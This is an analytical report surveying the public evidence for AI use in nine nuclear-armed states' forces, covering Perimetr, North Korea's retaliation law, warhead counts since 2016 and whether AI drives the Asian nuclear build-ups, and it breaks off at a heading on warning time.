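The effect of AI on nuclear risk depends partly on which systems armed forces already use and which are only planned. Public evidence about these systems falls into four grades. A fielded system is in regular service, a tested system has run in at least one trial, and an announced system is known only from a statement by an official, a researcher or a manufacturer. The weakest grade is inference, where an outsider reasons that a weapon probably contains AI because AI would be useful in it. Lists of military AI often mix all four grades, and many entries presented as facts are inferences.

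### The survey of China, India and the United States

The fullest comparison is Saalman's survey, which SIPRI published in February 2026. It covers national policies (postures), shared rules of conduct (norms), and weapons and the equipment around them (systems). For policies, Saalman started with government documents and added work by academics and retired officers. Governments publish little about the software inside their weapons, so she relied mainly on technical papers, press reports and company material for systems.

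She ranks the United States first for official openness, China a distant second and India last, based on what each government publishes and is willing to discuss. A July 2022 Indian defence ministry report on military AI covers robots, surveillance and supply chains without using the word "nuclear". Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear issues with her, and accounts of AI summits that drew lessons from nuclear disarmament are no longer online. China's 2017 national AI plan has one brief nuclear reference, to security at nuclear power plants. The American lead is fairly recent, since the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy also left out nuclear weapons.

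Her technical and press sources cover all three countries, but she sorts each country's systems under different headings. The Chinese headings include precision guidance, decision making and swarms, while the American ones include diagnostics, maintenance and stockpile management. Part of this contrast probably comes from the sources, so the headings alone don't establish that China uses AI mainly in weapons and the United States mainly in maintenance. Many of the American entries rely on US government press releases, whereas many of the Chinese ones rely on foreign studies of procurement and press reports about new weapons.

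### The United States

The best official evidence on AI in American nuclear command is testimony that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, gave to the Senate in March 2025. He said his command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, would use AI to speed up human decisions, while people kept authority over them. He also said it needed more data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". This describes a plan, so the testimony is evidence of intent and contains little information about what was in service at the time.

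The missiles themselves appear to contain no machine learning. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in documents on the submarine-launched Trident II. The land-based Minuteman III's guidance system is sophisticated but does not learn or adapt. She found more signs of AI in work on the B-52H bomber. The Air Force has used drones to scan the aircraft's surface for maintenance, and in 2023 it announced plans to fit B-52s with pods carrying AI-driven sensors. She considers similar uses likely on the B-2, but only because the two bombers have similar needs.

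AI has a documented role in maintaining US nuclear warheads. In March 2024 the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for this work, published a strategy for using AI in warhead design, manufacturing, certification and inspection. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would have access to its models for purposes including nuclear security. The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up research with AI in fields from biotechnology to nuclear fusion. None of these programmes brings AI closer to launch decisions, but better simulations could help a state keep or improve its warheads without test explosions.

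Conventional programmes are further along. A 2024 SIPRI paper describes software for detecting underwater threats that the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit developed in a year and put on existing uncrewed vehicles. It also reports work on using AI to track hypersonic missiles, and a large investment in labelled satellite images for training models. AI agents have flown the XQ-58A, an experimental combat drone, in formation with the nuclear-capable F-15E. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary rode in the X-62, a modified F-16, while AI flew it within 1,000 feet of a crewed fighter. These flights were tests, and nobody has reported nuclear weapons on either AI-piloted aircraft.

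The Pentagon also began to build institutions for this work. In December 2024 it announced four pilot projects using the most advanced commercial models, covering 15 uses from decision support to cybersecurity. The largest step came on 30 September 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia. The command did not yet exist, although headlines such as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* implied that it did. Congress still had to approve it, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* explains.

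Under the plan, a four-star officer would lead the new body from 1 October 2027. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a type of headquarters that runs operations in one region or for one function. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", which would give it some control over people, money and purchasing. Its work would include drones, AI, and command and control systems. Senators had proposed a similar command in their draft of the 2027 defence bill, but the bill was still pending in October.

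In the meantime, Project Agincourt is to prepare the way by pairing military operators with entrepreneurs. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* also describes Project Meridian, a study of future warfare led by Elon Musk, the drone manufacturer Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. The study is due to report in January 2027.

Press accounts of the speech mention no nuclear role for the command, and its relevance to nuclear risk is indirect. If the command works as planned, the United States will field more cheap sensors and strike drones, and Chinese planners will have to judge whether some of them could find mobile missile launchers.

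### China

China's arms control white paper of November 2025 lists strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response among the capabilities of its nuclear force, but gives few details of the equipment. Foreign analysts believe that China is adding warning satellites and several new kinds of radar to a layered network. Saalman reasons that AI would help the missile force sort the data, but she presents this as a possibility and cites no confirmed case.

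The evidence is firmer on conventional surveillance. In April 2022 China fitted AI to Jilin-1, a commercial Earth observation satellite, which reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. In May 2022 an AI-equipped Chinese satellite tracked the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The Taijing-4 03, a radar satellite that analysts believe carries AI processors, has taken images of the American naval base at Norfolk.

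The 95 per cent figure may not show how many of a state's hidden missiles the software could find. Precision, in the technical sense, is the share of flagged objects that the software has identified correctly. If it flags 100 objects as launchers and 95 of them are launchers, its precision is 95 per cent. But if it misses another 500, it has found only 95 of 595 launchers, or 16 per cent. An attacker planning a disarming strike needs this second figure, known as recall, to be close to 100 per cent. Ships at sea and a fixed naval base are also easier targets than a camouflaged truck.

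Most of the evidence about AI in delivery systems is inference. Saalman states in the summary that China has integrated precision guidance and manoeuvrability into the DF-26, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, but says in the detailed entry only that AI pattern recognition would improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy reported in 2022 that they had developed AI to predict the path of hypersonic gliders, which would help defend against such weapons. China's submarine-launched missiles do not appear in its discussions of AI.

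Chinese military contracts are better evidence than speculation about missiles, because they show what units were willing to pay for. They cover satellite image analysis, cyber warning, software for drone swarms and underwater vehicles. But most of the contracts in the survey date from 2020, before large language models became widely available, and come from a single 2021 study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy at Georgetown University. For the period since then, Saalman cites press reports that researchers connected an experimental military system to Baidu's Ernie Bot and that the armed forces use DeepSeek's models for non-combat support.

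A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that AI could upset stability by weakening the credibility of a retaliatory force, even without destroying it. The report said that American work on tracking mobile launchers worried both China and Russia. It suggested that a defender could attack the enemy's sensors or deceive its software, but warned that such measures could deepen mutual suspicion. In the United States, a 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory considered supplementing submarines with mobile land-based missiles, partly because AI and better sensors might make the submarines easier to find.

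### India and Pakistan

India's basic document on nuclear command is a press release of January 2003. It gives a Political Council under the prime minister the power to authorise nuclear use, while a council under the national security adviser supplies advice and carries out orders. The arrangement predates modern machine learning, and India has not published any account of AI being used in it.

The clearest statement on AI and Indian missiles came in February 2025, when the head of a state missile laboratory said that it was using AI to streamline production, including of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. Such software can find flaws in a design or predict how a component will perform. It could make missiles cheaper and more reliable, but it plays no part in choosing when or where to fire them. India has tested the Agni-V with several warheads that can strike separate targets, but this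 technology does not depend on AI.

Claims about AI in India's nuclear-capable aircraft are less certain. Saalman writes that the Rafale fighters delivered by 2022 include a French image-processing system up to 100 times faster than earlier models. But one of the reports she cites, from November 2024, describes an upgrade to the aircraft's reconnaissance pod, so the Indian jets may not have had the system on delivery. The claim that India's older Mirage 2000s may have some AI is weaker still, because it is inferred from France's AI upgrades to its own Mirages. India's uncrewed programmes, such as the Ghatak stealth drone and underwater vehicles, are mostly in development and have no declared nuclear mission.

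Far less is public about Pakistan. SIPRI reported in 2024 that the Pakistan Air Force, which operates nuclear-capable aircraft, has a research centre that is reportedly exploring machine learning, language processing and prediction. SIPRI found no reliable information on whether this work concerns nuclear delivery. India's wider industry makes it plausible that India leads Pakistan in nuclear uses of AI, but neither government has disclosed enough for outsiders to confirm or measure a lead.

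### Russia, Britain and France

There is little evidence that Russia has added anything newer to the rule-based software in its early-warning systems. According to SIPRI, studies suggest that Russia may be interested in machine learning for air and missile defence, and developers are reportedly working on an AI control function for the S-500 air-defence system. The best-known nuclear case is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that President Putin said in February 2024 was about to complete testing. Nobody outside the programme knows how its steering works. Older navigation software could guide a vehicle along a programmed route to a coastal city, so Poseidon's autonomy does not prove that it uses machine learning.

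Russian defence ministry researchers have written that current AI models are too opaque, fragile and hard to control, and that this is a major constraint on using them in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles. Chinese defence experts have expressed similar doubts about their own military's AI. Neither group has an obvious reason to belittle its own side's technology, though such papers do not bind a government.

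Britain and France publish more about conventional uses. The British defence ministry has worked with companies on training simulations that use generative AI and has examined language models for cyber defence. France is developing AI to analyse underwater sound. It also has a contract with the French company Preligens for software that identifies military equipment in satellite images. Preligens also supplies this software to NATO. None of this shows that AI has a role in British or French nuclear command.

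France's Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which designs the country's nuclear warheads, is working with the arms company Thales on language and image models for military intelligence and faster command. The project is hard to classify, because it would count as nuclear based on the institution involved but as conventional based on its purpose.

### Perimetr

Russia's Perimetr (or Perimeter), nicknamed the "dead hand", is the usual example of a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers who spoke after the cold war. By their account, commanders could switch the system on in a crisis. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as tremors, flashes and radiation, and checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and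 had lost contact, it passed launch authority to a few duty officers in a protected bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would radio launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew across the country.

The system entered service in the mid-1980s, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in a 2011 newspaper interview that it was still on duty. Its existence is well documented, but outsiders have to infer most of the rest, including whether Russia has modernised it, when it is switched on, and whether the bunker crew could refuse to launch. Popular accounts often leave out the crew and describe the system as fully automatic, a design that Soviet planners reportedly considered and rejected.

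Whether Perimetr counts as AI depends on the definition. It checks a list of conditions that its designers wrote in advance, so it could count as rule-based AI. SIPRI includes automated systems for transmitting launch orders in that category. There is no public evidence that Perimetr uses machine learning. The Soviet government automated part of its system for nuclear retaliation with 1970s and 1980s technology, for reasons unrelated to progress in AI.

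The system could either strengthen or weaken stability. Its defenders argue that a leader who trusts it can wait out a doubtful warning, because killing the leadership would not prevent retaliation. That should reduce the pressure to launch on warning. But if a natural disaster or an accident coincided with a communications failure after the system had been switched on, the bunker crew would have to decide whether to launch a nuclear strike with almost no information.

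### North Korea's nuclear law

North Korea's nuclear law, adopted on 8 September 2022, keeps all decisions about nuclear weapons with Kim Jong Un. Under its most discussed passage, if an attack endangers the command system of the nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* links this clause to fear of a "decapitation strike", an attack meant to kill the leadership, which American and South Korean forces have simulated in exercises.

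"Automatically" in North Korea's 2022 law need not refer to a machine. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (November 2022) draws on a study completed that August, shortly before the law appeared. The study sets out five ways North Korea could pass on a launch order if Kim were unable to give one. In the "automatic" model, which the article describes as closest to the law, Kim prepares or records an order beforehand. If the specified attack occurs, his subordinates transmit the order and crews fire the available missiles at preselected targets. The alternatives include naming a political successor or giving military commanders conditional authority before a war, both of which would require Kim to trust other people with nuclear weapons.

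The text also creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from decision to execution. 38 North takes this as a sign of "humans in the loop", though it doubts that they are meant to reconsider the plan. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* says the organisation's role will probably be "very nominal". The clauses these analysts quote do not mention AI or any device that would detect the attack or send the order. North Korea has not shown what equipment, if any, would carry out its published rule for automatic retaliation.

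The rule is dangerous even without software, because someone still has to judge whether an attack has endangered the command system, perhaps after communications have failed for some other reason. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists five conditions for nuclear use, several of which also apply when an attack is merely imminent. Because the arrangement depends so heavily on one man, his enemies have a reason to target him, and he has a reason to fire before they can. Machine learning could be used to recognise an attack. That would turn a political order into the kind of system that specialists in false alarms worry about, but there is no evidence that North Korea has built one.

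Press reports in May 2026 revived the story, but more detailed reports describe a constitution that sets out who commands the nuclear forces. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* repeated a claim by Britain's Telegraph that a new constitution demanded nuclear retaliation if an enemy assassinated Kim Jong Un. *North Korea's amended constitution redefines borders and rejects reunification* (Kim, Park and Reddy, 2026) draws on a document said to be the text approved in March, and reports that it appears to allow Kim Jong Un to delegate nuclear command to another official. The German broadcaster DW reports that the constitution places command of the nuclear forces with the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, a post Kim holds.

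The confusion probably arose because journalists read the clause from 2022 together with the new one. Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* has a similar headline, but according to its text, the revision lets the head of the nuclear command decide on retaliation under delegated authority. Babel considers the change a likely response to the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) also describes the change as a move to delegation.

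If these readings are right, North Korea has taken a step away from automatic retaliation by giving a second person a possible role in the decision. The risk then shifts from a prearranged order that nobody reviews to a subordinate who may have to decide with poor information.

### The inventory compared

The table combines the evidence from Saalman and SIPRI with the material on Perimetr and North Korea. A dash means that neither survey identifies a specific use; it is not evidence that none exists. Early warning has its own column, separate from the rest of NC3. The column for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) includes conventional systems.

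| State | Early warning | NC3 | ISR | Delivery systems | Uncrewed vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fielded: rule-based launch detection. Announced: AI to track hypersonic missiles | Announced: AI to speed up human decisions | Fielded: detection of underwater threats | Inferred: B-52 maintenance and planning | Tested: AI pilots on XQ-58A and X-62 |
| China | Announced: AI to predict paths of hypersonic gliders | Inferred: sorting of sensor data | Fielded: object recognition on a commercial satellite | Inferred: guidance of DF-26 and gliders | Announced: underwater vehicle for hunting submarines |
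| Russia | Fielded: rule-based launch detection | Fielded: Perimetr, with no sign of machine learning | – | Tested: Poseidon, with unknown software | Poseidon, as under delivery systems |
| Britain | – | – | Announced: faster sonar analysis with allies | – | – |
| France | – | – | Fielded: recognition of equipment in satellite images | Announced: image processing for the Rafale | – |
| India | Announced: research on deep learning for radar | – | Announced: fifty satellites with AI | Announced: AI in missile production. Inferred: image processing on Rafales | Announced: Ghatak drone and underwater vehicles |
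| Pakistan | – | – | – | – | – |
| North Korea | – | Law on automatic retaliation, with no mention of AI | – | Announced: Kim's call for AI in nuclear torpedoes | Announced: Kim's call for AI in underwater vehicles |

The best-documented uses of machine learning are in surveillance, outside the nuclear command systems. The most alarming cases, Perimetr and the North Korean law, do not involve machine learning as far as anyone can tell. This favours the view that AI affects nuclear risk in the near term through conventional forces. But secrecy could produce the same pattern, because governments have more reason to hide a change in nuclear command than a new satellite.

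How much each grade of evidence matters depends on the danger. A machine-learning model cannot cause a false alarm until someone connects it to a warning system, so only fielded systems count for that danger. But announcements and guesses about systems that never work can still make a state fear for its retaliatory force, so even the weak entries in the table are of some use as evidence of what a worried opponent might believe.

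### Problems with the evidence

The number of AI uses that an outsider can find depends on how much a state discloses as well as how much it has adopted. Suppose that two states each have 40 uses of AI in and around their nuclear forces. If one reveals half of them and the other reveals one in twenty, an outsider will find 20 in the first and two in the second, a tenfold difference due only to their disclosure rules. This problem is severe in the Euro-Atlantic, where the United States publishes a great deal and Russia very little, so a gap in the record does not show that Russia is behind. In South Asia, India and Pakistan have both disclosed few uses.

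States can also change how much they reveal about their use of AI. The United States has not withdrawn its 2022 promise to keep a human "in the loop", but without a newer posture review, it is uncertain whether the promise still reflects policy. A researcher who repeats the survey in two years may find that states publish fewer documents while using more AI.

The term "AI" is also used loosely. Manufacturers and officials have reasons to apply it to any automated product, and analysts sometimes apply it to weapons that merely steer themselves, as guided missiles have done for decades. The label is a poor guide to the threat, since a missile with older guidance can be more dangerous to an enemy silo than one with a badly trained neural network. Company claims need particular care. The American firm Rhombus Power says its software alerted the US government to imminent North Korean missile launches,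 but the claim is hard to check because the firm has not named the agencies that received the warnings.

The term "nuclear-related" is equally loose. Saalman describes the F-22 fighter as technically nuclear-capable, although the United States has never given it a nuclear role. She also lists the Akash, an Indian air-defence missile, among missiles used to carry nuclear warheads, while standard lists of India's nuclear forces leave it out. Such broad criteria make AI look more deeply embedded in nuclear forces than it is. But criteria can also be too narrow. An inventory limited to nuclear command would omit the DF-26, the Rafale's reconnaissance pod and the American software used to listen for underwater threats, all of which an opponent would have to worry about in a crisis.

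## The arms races in force data

Analysts estimate how many warheads a state has from its government's disclosures, estimates of how much plutonium and enriched uranium it has produced, and satellite images of its silos, submarines and launchers. These figures are good evidence of which states are building up and how fast, but weaker evidence of their reasons for doing so.

Most of the public figures come from one small group of researchers. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, who write SIPRI's survey, also work for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation in Washington. FAS (2026) and SIPRI give the same worldwide total of about 9,745 usable warheads, but because they share researchers, the match is not independent confirmation. The main separate source on China is the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, which draws on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

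### Warheads in 2016 and 2026

The table covers military stockpiles and excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantling. The older figures are the sums of deployed and stored warheads in SIPRI's survey for 2016, and the newer ones are from Kristensen and Korda.

| State | January 2016 | January 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,500 | 3,700 | Small, because the government has published its total in some years |
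| Russia | 4,490 | 4,400 | US Strategic Command says about 4,600 |
| Britain | 215 | 225 | Probably about 225 throughout; no official figures since 2021 |
| France | 290 | 290 | Small so far, but France stopped disclosing its total in March 2026 |
| China | 260 | 620 | No official figure; the FAS researchers said about 600 in July 2026 |
| India | 100–120 | 190 | No official figure; about 26 may be for missiles not yet in service |
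| Pakistan | 110–130 | 170 | No official figure |
| North Korea | 10 at most | 60 | Has material for at least 90; how many it has assembled is a guess |
| Israel | 80 | 90 | Does not confirm having any |

Small changes in these figures mean little. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads in July, 20 fewer than SIPRI's figure for January. That difference is as large as the growth SIPRI recorded for all of 2025. The ten-year changes in China, India and North Korea are too large for this kind of error to explain.

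### Russia and the United States without a treaty

In the Euro-Atlantic, the United States and Russia have large nuclear arsenals of similar size, with no agreed limit on them since New START expired in February 2026. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said after it expired that they would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did.

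Without inspections, outsiders cannot easily tell whether either side is keeping to the treaty's old limits. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* explains that the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried. By that rule, SIPRI's estimates come to about 1,420 warheads for the United States and about 1,650 for Russia. The Russian figure is over the old limit, but a 6 per cent error in the estimate could explain the excess.

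The United States and Russia could both quickly deploy more warheads from storage. The United States has about 3,500 strategic warheads and deploys fewer than half of them. Two hundred of its Minuteman III missiles carry one warhead each but could carry three, and about 925 submarine warheads are in storage. Russia has only about 810 strategic warheads in storage. If both countries loaded all their strategic warheads, the United States would have about 900 more than Russia on its long-range forces. Russia has more shorter-range warheads, about 1,800 compared with 200 for the United States, and New START never limited those. SIPRI considers it possible that the Trump administration will deploy more warheads now that the treaty has ended.

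In the next few years, the United States and Russia could expand their deployed arsenals faster by loading stored warheads than by building new missiles. The US Sentinel missile, the planned replacement for Minuteman III, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost estimate. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Britain and France are also planning for larger arsenals. Britain raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021, and France announced an increase of undisclosed size in March 2026.

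### China's build-up, with North Korea beside it

In its 2016 survey, SIPRI thought China was improving its nuclear forces without significantly enlarging them. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) uses Chinese-language sources to date the decision on the size of the new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. China was thus making the decision as SIPRI wrote, and outsiders saw clear evidence only years later. Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. The United States had 17 usable warheads for every Chinese one in 2016 and now has six.

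The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require much faster growth than in 2025. China had 620 in January 2026 and would have to add about 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. It added somewhat under 50 a year on average after 2019, and SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 in 2025. At 20 a year, China would have about 720 at the end of 2030. Avaz's *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa*, a Bosnian report on a draft of the Pentagon's study, says that the Pentagon noticed slower production in 2024 but kept its forecast. UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*, a Ukrainian report, says that US defence intelligence told Congress in 2026 that China planned about 400 more warheads within five years. Both forecasts may rest on secret evidence of new production plants, but neither follows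 from the published trend.

The silo count also overstates the size of the present force. *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reported that the final version of the Pentagon study, released in December 2025, called the build-up "historic". The study said that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields, so some 200 silos may still be empty. SIPRI assigns 150 warheads to the fields but has seen no public evidence that the loaded missiles carry any in peacetime. An attacker who did not know which silos were full would still have to aim at all of them. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, nearly half of the roughly 1,370 that the United States has on its missiles.

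China may also be keeping some weapons readier to fire. SIPRI listed no deployed Chinese warheads in 2016 and now thinks there may be about 34, based mostly on American reports of submarine patrols and missile drills. It calls this figure very uncertain.

The growth of North Korea's arsenal from at most ten warheads to about 60 is even harder to measure. Independent estimates of its highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025 ranged from 330 to 1,860 kilograms. The arsenal also matters to China, because the United States has long justified its missile defences by the threat from North Korea, and Chinese planners have to consider how well the same interceptors could stop Chinese missiles.

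### Golden Dome

The missile defence that now protects American territory has only 44 long-range interceptors, which are based in Alaska and California and designed to counter a limited attack by a state such as North Korea. If crews fired four at each incoming warhead, they could engage only 11 warheads.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, which he later named Golden Dome. It is meant to protect the United States against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. Its most ambitious part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in the first minutes after launch, while their engines are still burning. The order also covered ways to destroy missiles before launch, which is a form of counterforce. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and said the system would be working in about three years. The Congressional Budget Office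 estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone could cost up to $542 billion over 20 years.

China and Russia called the American missile defence plan "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025, and North Korea denounced it later that month. They are concerned because a system that could not stop 600 warheads might still stop the 30 that survived an American first strike.

Golden Dome came too late to have caused the build-ups already under way. In 2018 President Putin presented a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo as answers to earlier American missile defences. Russia said the cruise missile flew 14,000 kilometres in an October 2025 test. China tested a glider in 2021 that may be a step towards a weapon that enters orbit and comes down from an unexpected direction. Golden Dome can still influence how many such weapons the two countries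 build. Zhang expects the final size of China's force to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington buys.

AI's role in Golden Dome is mostly an inference from how quickly the system would have to act. A long-range missile burns its engines for only about three to five minutes, so software would have to do most of the missile tracking and interceptor assignment. An opponent could build more missiles in response without knowing whether that software would use machine learning.

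### India between China and Pakistan

In 2016 Pakistan probably had slightly more warheads than India. India has since overtaken Pakistan but fallen further behind China, which had between two and three warheads for each Indian one in 2016 and now has more than three.

India and China fought a border war in 1962. When India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Prime Minister Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton that one reason was a nuclear-armed neighbor that had attacked India in 1962. At least 20 Indian soldiers died in a clash on the disputed border in 2020. The nuclear rivalry between India and China has caused less alarm than the one between India and Pakistan because India and China both pledge no first use and keep most of their warheads in storage.

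India's missile ranges are the best evidence of what it is building against China. SIPRI assigns 48 warheads to the Agni-III, Agni-IV and Agni-V, which can fly more than 3,200 kilometres, farther than India needs to hit any part of Pakistan. The Agni-V can fly more than 5,000 kilometres and is thought to carry up to three warheads. For the smaller Agni-P, still in development, SIPRI cites reports of a manoeuvring warhead that could evade future Chinese and Pakistani missile defences.

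India's submarine force is less complete. Its current missile has a range of only 700 kilometres, so it is of little use against China's main cities. The successor should reach 3,500 kilometres but probably needs more tests. SIPRI thinks India may have begun to put about 12 warheads on one submarine for occasional patrols, which would be another departure from storing every warhead apart from its launcher. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports a recent FAS estimate that over 160 of India's roughly 190 warheads are assigned to operational launchers and the others are meant for new missiles.

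Pakistan's force has a different purpose. About 50 of its warheads are for missiles with ranges of 300 kilometres or less, meant for use against an invading Indian army. These include 24 warheads for the Nasr, which can fly only 70 kilometres. Pakistan has no need to match China and would keep these weapons even if India stopped building up its force against China.

### The chain from Washington to Islamabad

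Analysts often describe the Asian build-ups as a chain in which American weapons alarm China, Chinese weapons alarm India, and Indian weapons alarm Pakistan. There is some evidence for each link, but some links are stronger than others.

The first link is the best documented. In The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026), Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College connects China's conventional missile build-up, which began in the early 1990s, to the Gulf War of 1991, when American precision weapons led China's military to reassess its plans. Zhang argues that China built its nuclear force against the Soviet Union until the 1980s and stopped when it could hit Soviet cities. At that point, it had almost nothing that could reach the continental United States. After 2011, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary and worried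 that a small force would not survive American counterforce and missile defences.

The connection between China and India is looser. China sizes its force mainly against the United States, so India is reacting to weapons that China largely built for another purpose. India has also not tried to keep pace, adding roughly 80 warheads in ten years while China added 360.

Pakistan gives its reasons more openly. After the first test of the Ababeel missile in January 2017, its military said the weapon was meant to remain effective as missile defences spread in the region. General Khalid Kidwai, who had run Pakistan's nuclear planning, said in 2015 that the Shaheen-III needed a range of 2,750 kilometres to reach India's Andaman and Nicobar islands, where India might otherwise base weapons out of range. Yet SIPRI's warhead estimate for Pakistan did not rise in 2025, when its estimate for India rose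 by ten. This suggests that Pakistan does not automatically respond to Indian growth by expanding its own arsenal, though a response may take years.

| Link | Best-documented causes | Status of AI as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| United States to China | American counterforce, precision strike and missile defence | Stated worry: Chinese experts fear that AI will help the United States find mobile launchers |
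| China to India | China's nuclear status, border dispute and longer-range forces | Assumption |
| India to Pakistan | Indian missile defence, missile bases and conventional forces | Stated worry among regional experts, without a documented effect on warhead numbers |

AI is not a documented cause of warhead growth at any of the three links. The strongest evidence for the first link is the 2018 Tsinghua University report, which described Chinese concern about American tracking of mobile launchers. But by Zhang's dating, the report came out two or three years after China decided the size of its new force.

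### Does AI drive the build-ups?

The argument that AI speeds up arms races rests on the fear of losing the second strike. A simple formula shows why even a small change in the losses that planners expect could lead to many more warheads:

warheads needed = R ÷ ((1 − q) × (1 − d))

R is the number of warheads the state wants to land on its targets after suffering a first strike, q is the share of its force it expects to lose in that strike, and d is the share of the surviving warheads that missile defences would stop.

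Suppose that R is 50, expected losses (q) are 80 per cent and the enemy has no missile defence. The state needs 250 warheads. If its planners come to believe that AI will raise its losses to 92 per cent, they need 625. The best reason to take the argument seriously is that the requirement rises very steeply when expected losses are already high. An increase from 90 to 95 per cent doubles it.

Warhead counts alone cannot show why a state is expanding its arsenal. Under the same formula, planners also need 625 warheads if they still expect to lose 80 per cent of their force but think that missile defences will stop 60 per cent of the rest. A leader who wants a large arsenal for prestige might choose 625 without any calculation. An outsider would see the same number in all three cases.

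Some evidence supports explanations based on status and domestic politics. In announcing its 2026 yearbook, SIPRI said that states increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as "instruments of national power". Some American officials believe that China wants parity with the United States, though Zhang thinks China cannot reach it. China also stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1987 and kept a small arsenal for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a simple wish for status. A richer China under a more ambitious leader may want different things. The influence of domestic politics is easiest to see in the United States. Kristensen and Korda list corporate lobbying among the usual causes of modernisation, and they note that the government dismissed apparently workable and possibly far cheaper alternatives before it approved Sentinel.

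The timing of the build-ups is better evidence of AI's role than their size. China chose the scale of its force in 2015–16, before it published its national AI plan in 2017 and before the United States had put much machine learning into military surveillance. AI is therefore unlikely to have started China's build-up, although fear of AI may have helped sustain or enlarge it since. Russia's reasons for starting its exotic weapons also predate modern AI, and Pakistan had the Nasr in service by 2013.

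The types of weapon a state buys also offer clues to its motives. If China feared that AI would expose its mobile launchers, it would have reason to rely less on hiding and more on numbers, and its 320 silos are consistent with that. They are also consistent with a plan to launch on warning, which predates AI by decades. Missile defence alone explains them less well, because a state that mainly wanted to overwhelm interceptors would probably put several warheads on each missile, and SIPRI doubts that China has done so in the new fields. Single-warhead silos are better suited to surviving an attack, because an enemy must use at least one warhead on each silo to destroy only one of China's. This supports Zhang's emphasis on survival but does not show whether planners worried about accurate missiles, better satellites or AI.

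Comparing countries is also inconclusive. The smaller arsenals in Asia grew while the American and Russian ones shrank, as one would expect if fear of AI were strongest among weaker states. But North Korea, India and Pakistan came late to nuclear weapons and were still completing their forces, so their arsenals would probably have grown anyway. Pakistan should also be among the most fearful states by this reasoning, yet its arsenal has grown more slowly than India's.

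Britain came closest to officially saying that new technology requires more warheads. Its 2021 defence review justified a higher warhead ceiling partly by "technological and doctrinal threats". The passage did not mention AI, and the defence secretary pointed to Russian missile defences when journalists asked why the ceiling had risen.

Future data could better separate the causes of China's build-up if those causes started to move in different directions. If Congress cut most of Golden Dome while the United States kept improving its AI surveillance, a slower Chinese build-up would point to missile defence as the main cause. Continued growth would make fear of detection or a wish for status more likely. This test would need reliable figures, but Kristensen and Korda find that nuclear-armed states are generally disclosing less about their arsenals.

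## Calculations of warning time and of the survival of hidden forces

A state that fears a disarming first strike can plan to launch its missiles before the attack lands, or hide enough of them to retaliate afterwards. Missile flight times limit the first option, while the second depends on how large an area an attacker would have to search or bombard. Published figures allow rough estimates of both.

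### How many minutes leaders have

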